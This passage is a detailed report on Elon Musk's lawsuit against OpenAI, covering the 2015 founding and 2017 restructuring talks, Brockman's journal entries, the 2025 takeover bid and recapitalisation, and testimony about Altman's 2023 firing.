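# Musk v. OpenAI: the lawsuit, the 2025 takeover bid and the board-crisis record

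## How OpenAI was founded and why Musk sued, 2015 to August 2024

*Musk v. Altman* is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and two of his co-founders there, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. Musk accused them of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business for private profit. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

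### The charity of 2015

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. It still exists as the OpenAI Foundation. The founders wanted someone other than Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in a ruling of 15 January 2026, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders agreed, in emails she quotes, that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology.

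The founders wrote these hopes into the certificate of incorporation. The corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the benefit of the public, and it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". The commitment to openness was softer, saying that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI (2025) quoted that sentence in full when it asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. Her own quotation stops before "when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, replacing the aim of open-sourcing the technology with the aim of distributing it.

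Musk was one of the largest donors. Judge Gonzalez Rogers put his gifts at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. She treated that sum as undisputed after the two sides had exchanged evidence. Before that exchange, Musk had alleged in his August 2024 complaint that he gave more than $44 million, according to *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI Again Over Fraud and Breach of Contract* (McKay, 2024). The judge did not reconcile the two figures. Musk also donated Tesla cars, which went to four employees, but these would not account for the difference of about $6 million.

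Musk gave all of the money to OpenAI through intermediaries. He first paid YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money, and keeps only the right to advise which charity should receive it. OpenAI's lawyers later based an argument on this arrangement.

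### What the founders wrote about structure and openness

Much of the early record became public because one side or the other selected and released it. OpenAI published emails on its website on 5 March 2024 and again on 13 December 2024. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, and filed extracts in court.

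In its December post, OpenAI (2024) described an exchange from 20 November 2015. Altman had proposed a Delaware nonprofit whose board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not "seem optimal" and that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. OpenAI offers this as proof that Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before the nonprofit existed. However, Musk was commenting on a draft in an email, and he went on to fund the nonprofit.

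In the March post, OpenAI (2024) quoted Musk urging his co-founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and saying he would cover whatever others did not provide. They announced $1 billion, but the nonprofit received about $133 million from all donors between 2016 and 2020. The post also includes an exchange in which Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

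Musk testified in his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. The "Yup" email and the words "when applicable" considerably weaken his claim about the first condition but are irrelevant to the second, which became the centre of the case.

### The 2017 talks about a for-profit company

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed donations would not pay for the computers they needed. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. The next day Brockman wrote about a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his link to OpenAI. Brockman said Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now".

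Both sides rely on Brockman's notes of a call that September. Musk's lawyers quoted his phrase "essentially philanthropic endeavor" to show that he wanted OpenAI to stay a charity. OpenAI printed the surrounding words in its reply of 16 January 2026, *The truth Elon left out*. Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that would be both philanthropic and a "B-corp or C-corp". A C-corp is an ordinary company. By B-corp the founders meant a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Musk added that he would not shut down the nonprofit, which should still exist "in some form". The longer extract is hard to reconcile with any claim that Musk opposed a for-profit company in principle, but it does support the narrower claim that he expected the charity to survive.

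The talks then turned to control. Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk was almost immovable on wanting 50 to 60 percent of the equity. In an email about a week later, Musk proposed that his investment round carry the right to appoint four directors and that holders of common stock appoint three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly and described an eventual board of sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. He also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

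Sutskever and Brockman backed out on 20 September, in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he had said he did not want such control, he had shown in the negotiation that it mattered greatly to him. They also worried about buying hardware through Tesla, Musk's car company, because Tesla owed its duty to shareholders. In the same email, they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive, and they admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their own decisions.

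Musk replied nine minutes later that the others could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (His reply is dated the same day in OpenAI's post and the next day in the judge's order.) Brockman also sent word through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit.

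Musk based his fraud claim on these sentences, arguing that they were false assurances and that he kept giving because of them. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI called them expressions of present feeling and pointed out that Musk had already stopped his quarterly payments in August. Musk's testimony helps both sides. He said he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled", which suggests that he did not believe Altman. But he also said that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as an open-source nonprofit, and he did pay the rent for three more years.

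### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes on his computer, and Musk's side calls these notes a diary. Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in her January 2026 order, and OpenAI published longer extracts the next day. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

Brockman's most important entry is from 6 November 2017. After breakfast with Sutskever he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He thought they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". If they converted, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Later in the entry, after talking to Musk about fundraising, he added that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".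 Within days he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Musk reads the entry as a confession that his co-founders hid their plan while they reassured him. OpenAI says "committed" refers to specific terms that Musk had sent through Zilis in October: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. By this account, Brockman was explaining to himself why it would be dishonest to accept those terms, and he and Sutskever never accepted them. OpenAI also says Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a B-corp.

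The fuller text helps OpenAI in one respect. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted a franker message saying, in effect, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He also ranked a well-funded nonprofit second among his options, so the entry is not evidence of a settled plan. But he thought Musk could fairly complain about the concealment of a wish that he and Sutskever already held, and OpenAI's explanation of "committed" does not answer that complaint. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that the notes could support a finding of intent to deceive, and left the matter for trial.

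### Musk leaves, and the nonprofit creates a company

Musk next proposed a merger with Tesla. By OpenAI's account, he also agreed in mid-January 2018 to raise $10 billion by selling a new digital currency, then dropped the idea. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered the same day that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, because their biggest tool was "the moral high ground". In early February Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it exactly right. The others declined. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. He promised to keep donating and advising, and publicly cited a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work.

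OpenAI says that when Musk left, he wished it well in trying to raise billions of dollars but expected the attempt to fail. That December he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

By then Altman was working on a way to raise such sums. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and profits beyond it would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main investor. The dates below come from the order on FindLaw, except for that of the December 2018 email, which OpenAI published.

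| Date | Event | What Musk heard or said |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2018 | Altman has draft terms for the capped-profit arm | Altman sends them to Musk, who does not reply |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman is negotiating to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft | Altman tells Musk by email; Musk answers "Sounds good" |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit arm | Altman sends a draft on 6 March; on 11 March Musk asks him to make explicit that he has no financial interest in it |
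| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, with rights to profits of up to $20 billion | Microsoft announces the deal publicly |
| September 2020 | News that Microsoft has an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model | Musk writes publicly that this seems "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI; he makes his last payment on 14 September |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests $2 billion, with rights to up to $12 billion | No response from Musk appears in the order |
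| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, with rights to up to $60 billion at first | Musk says that only now did he discover the full extent of the change |

In California, a plaintiff must file a fraud claim within three years of when they discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so what he knew before August 2021 was decisive. Most of the entries in the table are from before that date.

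The cap on profits was above $250 billion, and OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into the new company. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk either fact. Musk received a draft announcement in March 2019, with Altman's assurance that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

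By October 2022 Musk was complaining to Altman in private. Altman texted back that he agreed "this feels bad" and again offered him shares in the capped-profit arm, which Musk had previously turned down. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial in May 2026 that Musk had never raised a concern with him that the investments broke a commitment.

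### The first lawsuit, February to June 2024

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and a group of OpenAI companies on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He alleged that when he funded OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had agreed to keep it a nonprofit that would develop technology for the public and keep its code open. He called this the "Founding Agreement" and asked the court to enforce it. He also asked the court to determine whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, might already count as AGI, which could have affected OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024).

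OpenAI first responded in public, by publishing emails on 5 March. The next day, its lawyers asked for special case management in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), arguing that the claims involved AI technology and spanned almost a decade. They denied that any founding agreement existed and called the suit frivolous. Fortune (2024) reported that they also suspected Musk of using discovery to learn about OpenAI's technology and asked the court to police his requests for documents.

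The court never ruled on whether there was a contract. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and Fortune (2024) noted that he gave no explanation.

### The federal complaint of August 2024

On 5 August Musk filed again, this time in the federal court for Northern California. He again sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's companies. He did not yet sue Microsoft, although he described it as Altman's partner in the alleged scheme. In February he had sued over a broken agreement, but *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) alleges that he was the victim of a "long con", in which Altman had used the idea of a charity from the start to obtain his money, his name and his help with recruiting.

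The contract claims remained, but they were now sixth to eighth of fifteen. Fraud came first, followed by claims under federal racketeering law. Musk asked the court to place OpenAI's gains in a constructive trust, which would require the defendants to hold for him whatever they had obtained through his contributions. He also asked it to declare Microsoft's licence void, according to 6abc's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson referred reporters back to Musk's old emails, ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI* reported. In October the company's lawyers told the court that Musk had taken "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" and padded it with new accusations, as quoted by Fortune (2024).

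The jibe was unkind but mostly accurate. A claim for breach of contract requires a contract, and Musk could point only to emails and a certificate of incorporation. Fraud requires a false statement on which the victim reasonably relied, and the assurances of September 2017 might at least have qualified. Gonzalez Rogers later dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract, and in October 2025 Musk dropped the claim for breach of an implied one.

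He chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead, a claim that a defendant holds a benefit it would be unfair to keep. A plaintiff can make this claim without proving that the parties had an actual contract. Musk alleged that OpenAI had accepted his money on the understanding that it would remain an open nonprofit, then abandoned that understanding and kept the benefit.

Musk later amended the August complaint to add the other claim that came to matter, breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use property given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. Whether a gift creates one depends largely on how specific its purpose is. Under the rules that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general use does not. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were for general use and that it had reported no restricted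 donations in its tax filings, while Musk pointed to his two conditions.

Musk also had to show standing, the right to bring a particular claim. Charities normally answer to the state attorney general, partly to protect them from harassing lawsuits. OpenAI argued that a donor who keeps no right to get the property back cannot sue, and that Musk was not the donor because YC.org and the donor-advised funds owned the money when it reached OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She held that the person who creates a charitable trust has a special interest in seeing it carried out, and that Musk did not lose that interest by giving through an intermediary that followed his advice.

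## The takeover bid and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, November 2024 to October 2025

While Musk was suing over the structure OpenAI had adopted in 2019, OpenAI was preparing to replace it. Under that structure, the nonprofit's board controlled a capped-profit arm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 to turn this arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation, which would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but give up control, and would spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health and education.

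OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that training GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3, and that investors and recruits were used to ordinary shares, not capped profit interests. Some investors had insisted on a right to withhold promised money, or to get money back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI had two years to do so.

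### Musk's motion and the first outside briefs

On 29 November 2024 Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops conduct until the court decides the case. He asked her to bar any step towards turning the nonprofit into a for-profit business and any transfer of its material assets. He also asked her to stop OpenAI from dealing with companies in which a defendant had a financial interest, and to act on two antitrust complaints.

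At a hearing on 4 February 2025, the judge told Musk's lawyers that their wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. She also asked why anyone would give $45 million without a written contract. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, replied that Musk and Altman had been close and that there were emails and texts. Despite her doubts, the judge thought it plausible that Musk was telling the truth and wanted a jury to hear him.

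By then several outsiders had sent her amicus briefs, which are filings from non-parties who want to inform the court. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, supported Musk's motion in late December. It argued that the directors of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh safety against shareholders' returns, whereas the nonprofit had a legal duty to put the public first. OpenAI's charter also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and Encode argued that a company answerable to investors would have less reason to keep that promise.

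Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, filed a few days later but did not take Musk's side. She told the court that she was reviewing the plan herself to make sure OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose, and that Delaware law gave her the authority to do so. The federal antitrust agencies also filed a statement, which addressed only the antitrust claims. Gonzalez Rogers cited none of these filings when she ruled on the motion.

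### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February, six days after the hearing and before any ruling, Musk bid for the assets he had asked the court to freeze. Toberoff sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent offering $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, mainly its control of the capped-profit arm and its right to profits above the investors' caps. xAI led the bid, backed by Valor, Atreides, Emanuel Capital, Eight Partners, Vy Fund III, Baron Capital and others who stayed anonymous.

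*Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion 'all cash' OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the group expected to pay entirely in cash and did not make the deal depend on outside loans. The group wanted access to OpenAI's books, records, facilities and certain staff before closing, and left the final price open to negotiation. The offer would expire on 10 May, or earlier if OpenAI rejected it in writing or both sides abandoned the deal.

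OpenAI's lawyers gave the letter to the judge two days later and argued that Musk could not both try to buy the assets and try to block any transfer of them. His team answered that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion, according to Kowatek's *Elon Musk's full offer letter to buy OpenAI reveals five key details*. Otherwise, they said, the charity should get what an independent buyer would pay. That answer reconciles the two positions, but it also suggests that Musk valued the bid at least partly as a way to stop the conversion.

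Altman had already turned the offer down on social media. The board rejected it unanimously on 14 February, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

### Why the price mattered

A charity's directors may not hand its property to private owners for less than it is worth, and state attorneys general can go to court if directors try. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would give up its control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps in return for shares. Someone therefore had to value both, and control was harder to price because no market existed for it.

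Musk's bid put a price on control of OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, said in The Star's *Elon Musk-led group makes US$97.4bil bid for control of OpenAI* (2025) that if OpenAI valued the nonprofit's interests at less than the bid, "they would have to show why". The board could still refuse to sell. A company's directors often owe shareholders the best price in a sale, but the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, as Fortune (2025) explained, and could decide that Musk's ownership would not serve it. Even if they refused his bid, they would need to justify any later decision to give up control for less.

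Press reports in late 2024 had suggested that the nonprofit would receive about a quarter of the new company. The table compares the bid with that figure and with what the nonprofit eventually received.

| Basis | Whole company | Nonprofit's interest | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported plan, late 2024 | $157 billion | about $39 billion | about 25% |
| Musk's bid, at the late 2024 valuation | $157 billion | $97.4 billion | 62% |
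| Musk's bid, at the valuation of March 2025 | $300 billion | $97.4 billion | 32% |
| Recapitalisation, October 2025 | $500 billion | about $130 billion | 26% |

The second row shows the comparison that made headlines; *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* put the bid at more than 60 percent of OpenAI's value in late 2024. That comparison overstates the gap, because OpenAI was already raising money at a much higher price. The bid was about a third of the $300 billion valuation in the round OpenAI announced on 31 March. That is still more than a quarter, but a buyer normally pays extra for control.

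### The order of 4 March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). To win a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to succeed at trial, that he is likely to suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California also accept "serious questions" about the merits in place of likely success, if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the plaintiff and he meets the other two requirements.

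On the first point, she considered whether Musk's emails with his co-founders could amount to a contract or create a charitable trust. There was no contract or gift document setting out terms. OpenAI argued that there was also no evidence its founders had sought his money on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit. She disagreed, because Altman and Brockman had reassured him about their motives when he seemed upset. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself. She called the question "a toss-up", which was not enough.

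If a trust existed, Gonzalez Rogers wrote, stopping a breach would serve the public interest, and the balance of hardship would certainly favour Musk, since Altman and Brockman had renounced any intent to enrich themselves through OpenAI. Donors to a charity get tax deductions, so the public helps to pay for it, and she agreed with Musk that using that money to turn a charity into a business causes "significant and irreparable harm". A judge more willing to use the "serious questions" test might have granted the injunction on these findings. Gonzalez Rogers held that the other factors depended on the first, and ended her analysis there.

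She mentioned the bid only in a footnote, where she wrote that she did not need to consider it but that it undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm. She also refused his request about self-dealing, because neither he nor Zilis was still a member of the nonprofit and the attorney general had not authorised them to sue. She rejected both antitrust requests as well.

The judge then offered a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the charitable trust claim, and perhaps the contract claims, if the parties put the rest on hold. She expected that the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028, but the trial began in April 2026. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took the order as a warning that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, according to Stanford Law School's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). That is a fair reading, because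 although OpenAI had won the motion, it now had to restructure with a trial ahead, before a judge who had said that an unlawful conversion would injure the public.

### Implied contract, the former employees and California

On 1 May, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed the claim for an express contract, one stated in words, because the emails did not amount to one. She allowed the claim for an implied-in-fact contract, an agreement shown by conduct, to go forward. At this stage she considered only whether Musk's allegations, if true, would establish such a contract and a breach of it. Musk later dropped the claim, so no one decided whether the contract existed.

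OpenAI also argued that Musk had brought his fraud claim too late, because Altman had emailed him about the capped-profit arm in 2019. The judge responded in the order that the email did not concern the nonprofit itself, whose status was the subject of the alleged promises, and that she could not yet rule that the claim was late.

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers refused to let twelve former OpenAI employees file an amicus brief, which they had asked to do in April through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They argued that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission, that managers had used it to recruit staff, and that removing it would break commitments people had relied on. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the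 brief because it contained factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions, but she did not say whether the claims were true.

Musk had also named Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, as a party and asked for permission to sue on the state's behalf. In April Bonta declined to join the suit. His office did not see how the suit served the public interest and was concerned that Musk wanted the charity's assets for himself. Bonta kept his own investigation of OpenAI open.

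### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025, accusing Musk and xAI of a long campaign of harassment. It said Musk had called for a pause in AI development while secretly setting up a competitor, demanded internal records on a pretext, and filed and then dropped the state lawsuit. Both legal claims, however, concerned the bid, which OpenAI alleged was a sham. One claim was for unfair competition under California law, and the other was for unlawful interference with OpenAI's relations with investors, employees and customers. OpenAI asked for damages and an order barring Musk from similar conduct in the future.

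Some of OpenAI's evidence was good. The letter contained no proof of financing. Ron Baron, the head of Baron Capital, said on television that he had committed only $5 million, and by OpenAI's account suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI also traced the figure of $97.4 billion to a character called 974 Praf in a novel by Iain Banks, one of Musk's favourite authors. It complained too that the bid had raised the minimum price for the nonprofit's interests, but a higher price would hardly harm the nonprofit. Toberoff replied that the offer was serious, and that it was telling that OpenAI treated paying fair market value as interference.

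Musk asked the judge to dismiss or delay the counterclaims. He relied on California's litigation privilege, which protects statements made in connection with a lawsuit. On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused. She held that publicising the bid in the media was too far removed from advocacy in court for the privilege to apply (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). In the same ruling she dismissed Musk's amended racketeering claims (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025).

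She had decided only that the counterclaims could proceed. The May 2026 verdict that Fortune (2026) reported was on Musk's claims, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the bid was a sham.

The bid mattered at the trial. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to exclude Musk's testimony and documents about xAI and the bid, because his credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue. On 30 April 2026, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which allowed much wider questioning about the bid, according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

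### The reversal of May 2025 and the October recapitalisation

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control of the capped-profit arm. The arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit would therefore still lose its claim on everything above the caps, and the question of fair value remained open.

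OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

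Bonta and Jennings had negotiated the terms on which they would not object:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes, and it promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

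These are real powers, but at closing every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the Foundation was supposed to oversee.

The percentages owned by the Foundation and Microsoft have probably changed since the closing, because new shares dilute existing holders who do not buy their part. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion after raising money in March 2026, according to Good Morning America (2026). A 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion at that price.

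The attorneys general's decisions did not resolve Musk's case. In its agreement with Bonta, OpenAI accepted that the deal would have "no impact on any other case". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell the jury that they had negotiated with both offices, but not what the offices had decided.

### Why OpenAI changed course

Taylor said in May 2025 that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. He did not credit Musk, but OpenAI was unlikely to credit a competitor who was suing it, so the omission is weak evidence that Musk had no influence.

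The attorneys general seem the most likely to have forced the change. They could go to court to block the plan regardless of what happened to Musk's suit, and the October terms reflect their demands. The civic leaders acted largely by appealing to them. In April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets, and a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter urging both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. It is unclear how much these campaigns influenced the officials, who were already investigating.

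SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Such deadlines explain why OpenAI restructured at all and why it finished in October, but not why the nonprofit kept control, which investors had no obvious reason to want.

The lawsuit probably made the original plan riskier. It led to a possible trial and a judge's public warning about harm to taxpayers, and the bid gave both attorneys general a price to ask about. OpenAI itself alleged that the bid had complicated the reorganisation, but it was claiming damages and so had a reason to exaggerate. The timing also suggests that the lawsuit had some influence. In its filing of 9 April, OpenAI was still defending a plan to exchange the nonprofit's economic interest for shares, without promising that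 the nonprofit would keep control. The ruling that allowed Musk's main claims to proceed came on 1 May, four days before the reversal. But OpenAI was already talking to the attorneys general, and its board is unlikely to have redesigned a company of that size in four days.

Musk's lawyer Toberoff called the announced reversal a dodge, arguing that charitable assets would still go to private owners, and said the suit would continue.

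## What the case revealed about Altman's firing in November 2023

While OpenAI was redesigning its structure, Musk's lawyers were collecting evidence about the one time the nonprofit's board had tried to remove Altman. The board fired him as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It replaced him with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Only one of the four directors who had fired him, Adam D'Angelo, joined the new board, alongside Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI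 published the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it did not publish a full report.

### Why Musk's lawyers wanted the evidence

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing, even though Musk was suing over promises made in 2017. Hixson agreed that the documents were relevant to the charitable trust and fraud claims, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. He also granted Musk's request for material on Altman's and Brockman's alleged conflicts of interest, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

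The evidence could help Musk's fraud and charitable trust claims. The fraud claim depended partly on whether jurors believed Altman, and they might not if his former colleagues called him a liar. On the charitable trust claim, the evidence suggested that the board had little control over its own company, because it could not get accurate information from its chief executive or keep him out after firing him.

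Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers later called this line of questioning "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Its relevance was also limited, because Musk had left the board almost six years before the firing, and nothing that happened in 2023 could show what Altman had promised him in 2017 or when Musk should have realised the promise was broken. But OpenAI used the subject too. When Ilya Sutskever's lawyer objected that the board's procedure was irrelevant, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, insisted on asking about it because she wanted to show that the directors had been careless.

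### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, the independent directors. He had already told them of his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for screenshots. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make these discussions "disappear". He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

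Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after several departures in 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. That is hard to reconcile with his deposition, in which he said he had written the memo because the directors asked for it.

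The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and Eddy established that Sutskever had done little checking.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | No, he did not ask Lightcap |
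| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | No, he did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about whether OpenAI's legal chief, Jason Kwon, thought a new model needed a safety review | Murati's screenshots | No, he did not ask Kwon |
| Altman set Murati against Daniela Amodei, a former colleague | Murati | He described no check |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for criticising him | Material that included Murati's screenshots | No, he did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
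| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman, at least in part | He was a witness himself |

Sutskever said he had not thought to speak to the people named, because he fully believed Murati. The memo listed other colleagues the board might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He admitted that he had not known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he had learned nothing since that changed his view. He called the process before the firing "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

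Sutskever had tested very few of the claims he sent the directors, and his main source was the person they then chose to replace Altman, though neither fact makes the claims false.

### The Brockman memo and Sutskever's shares

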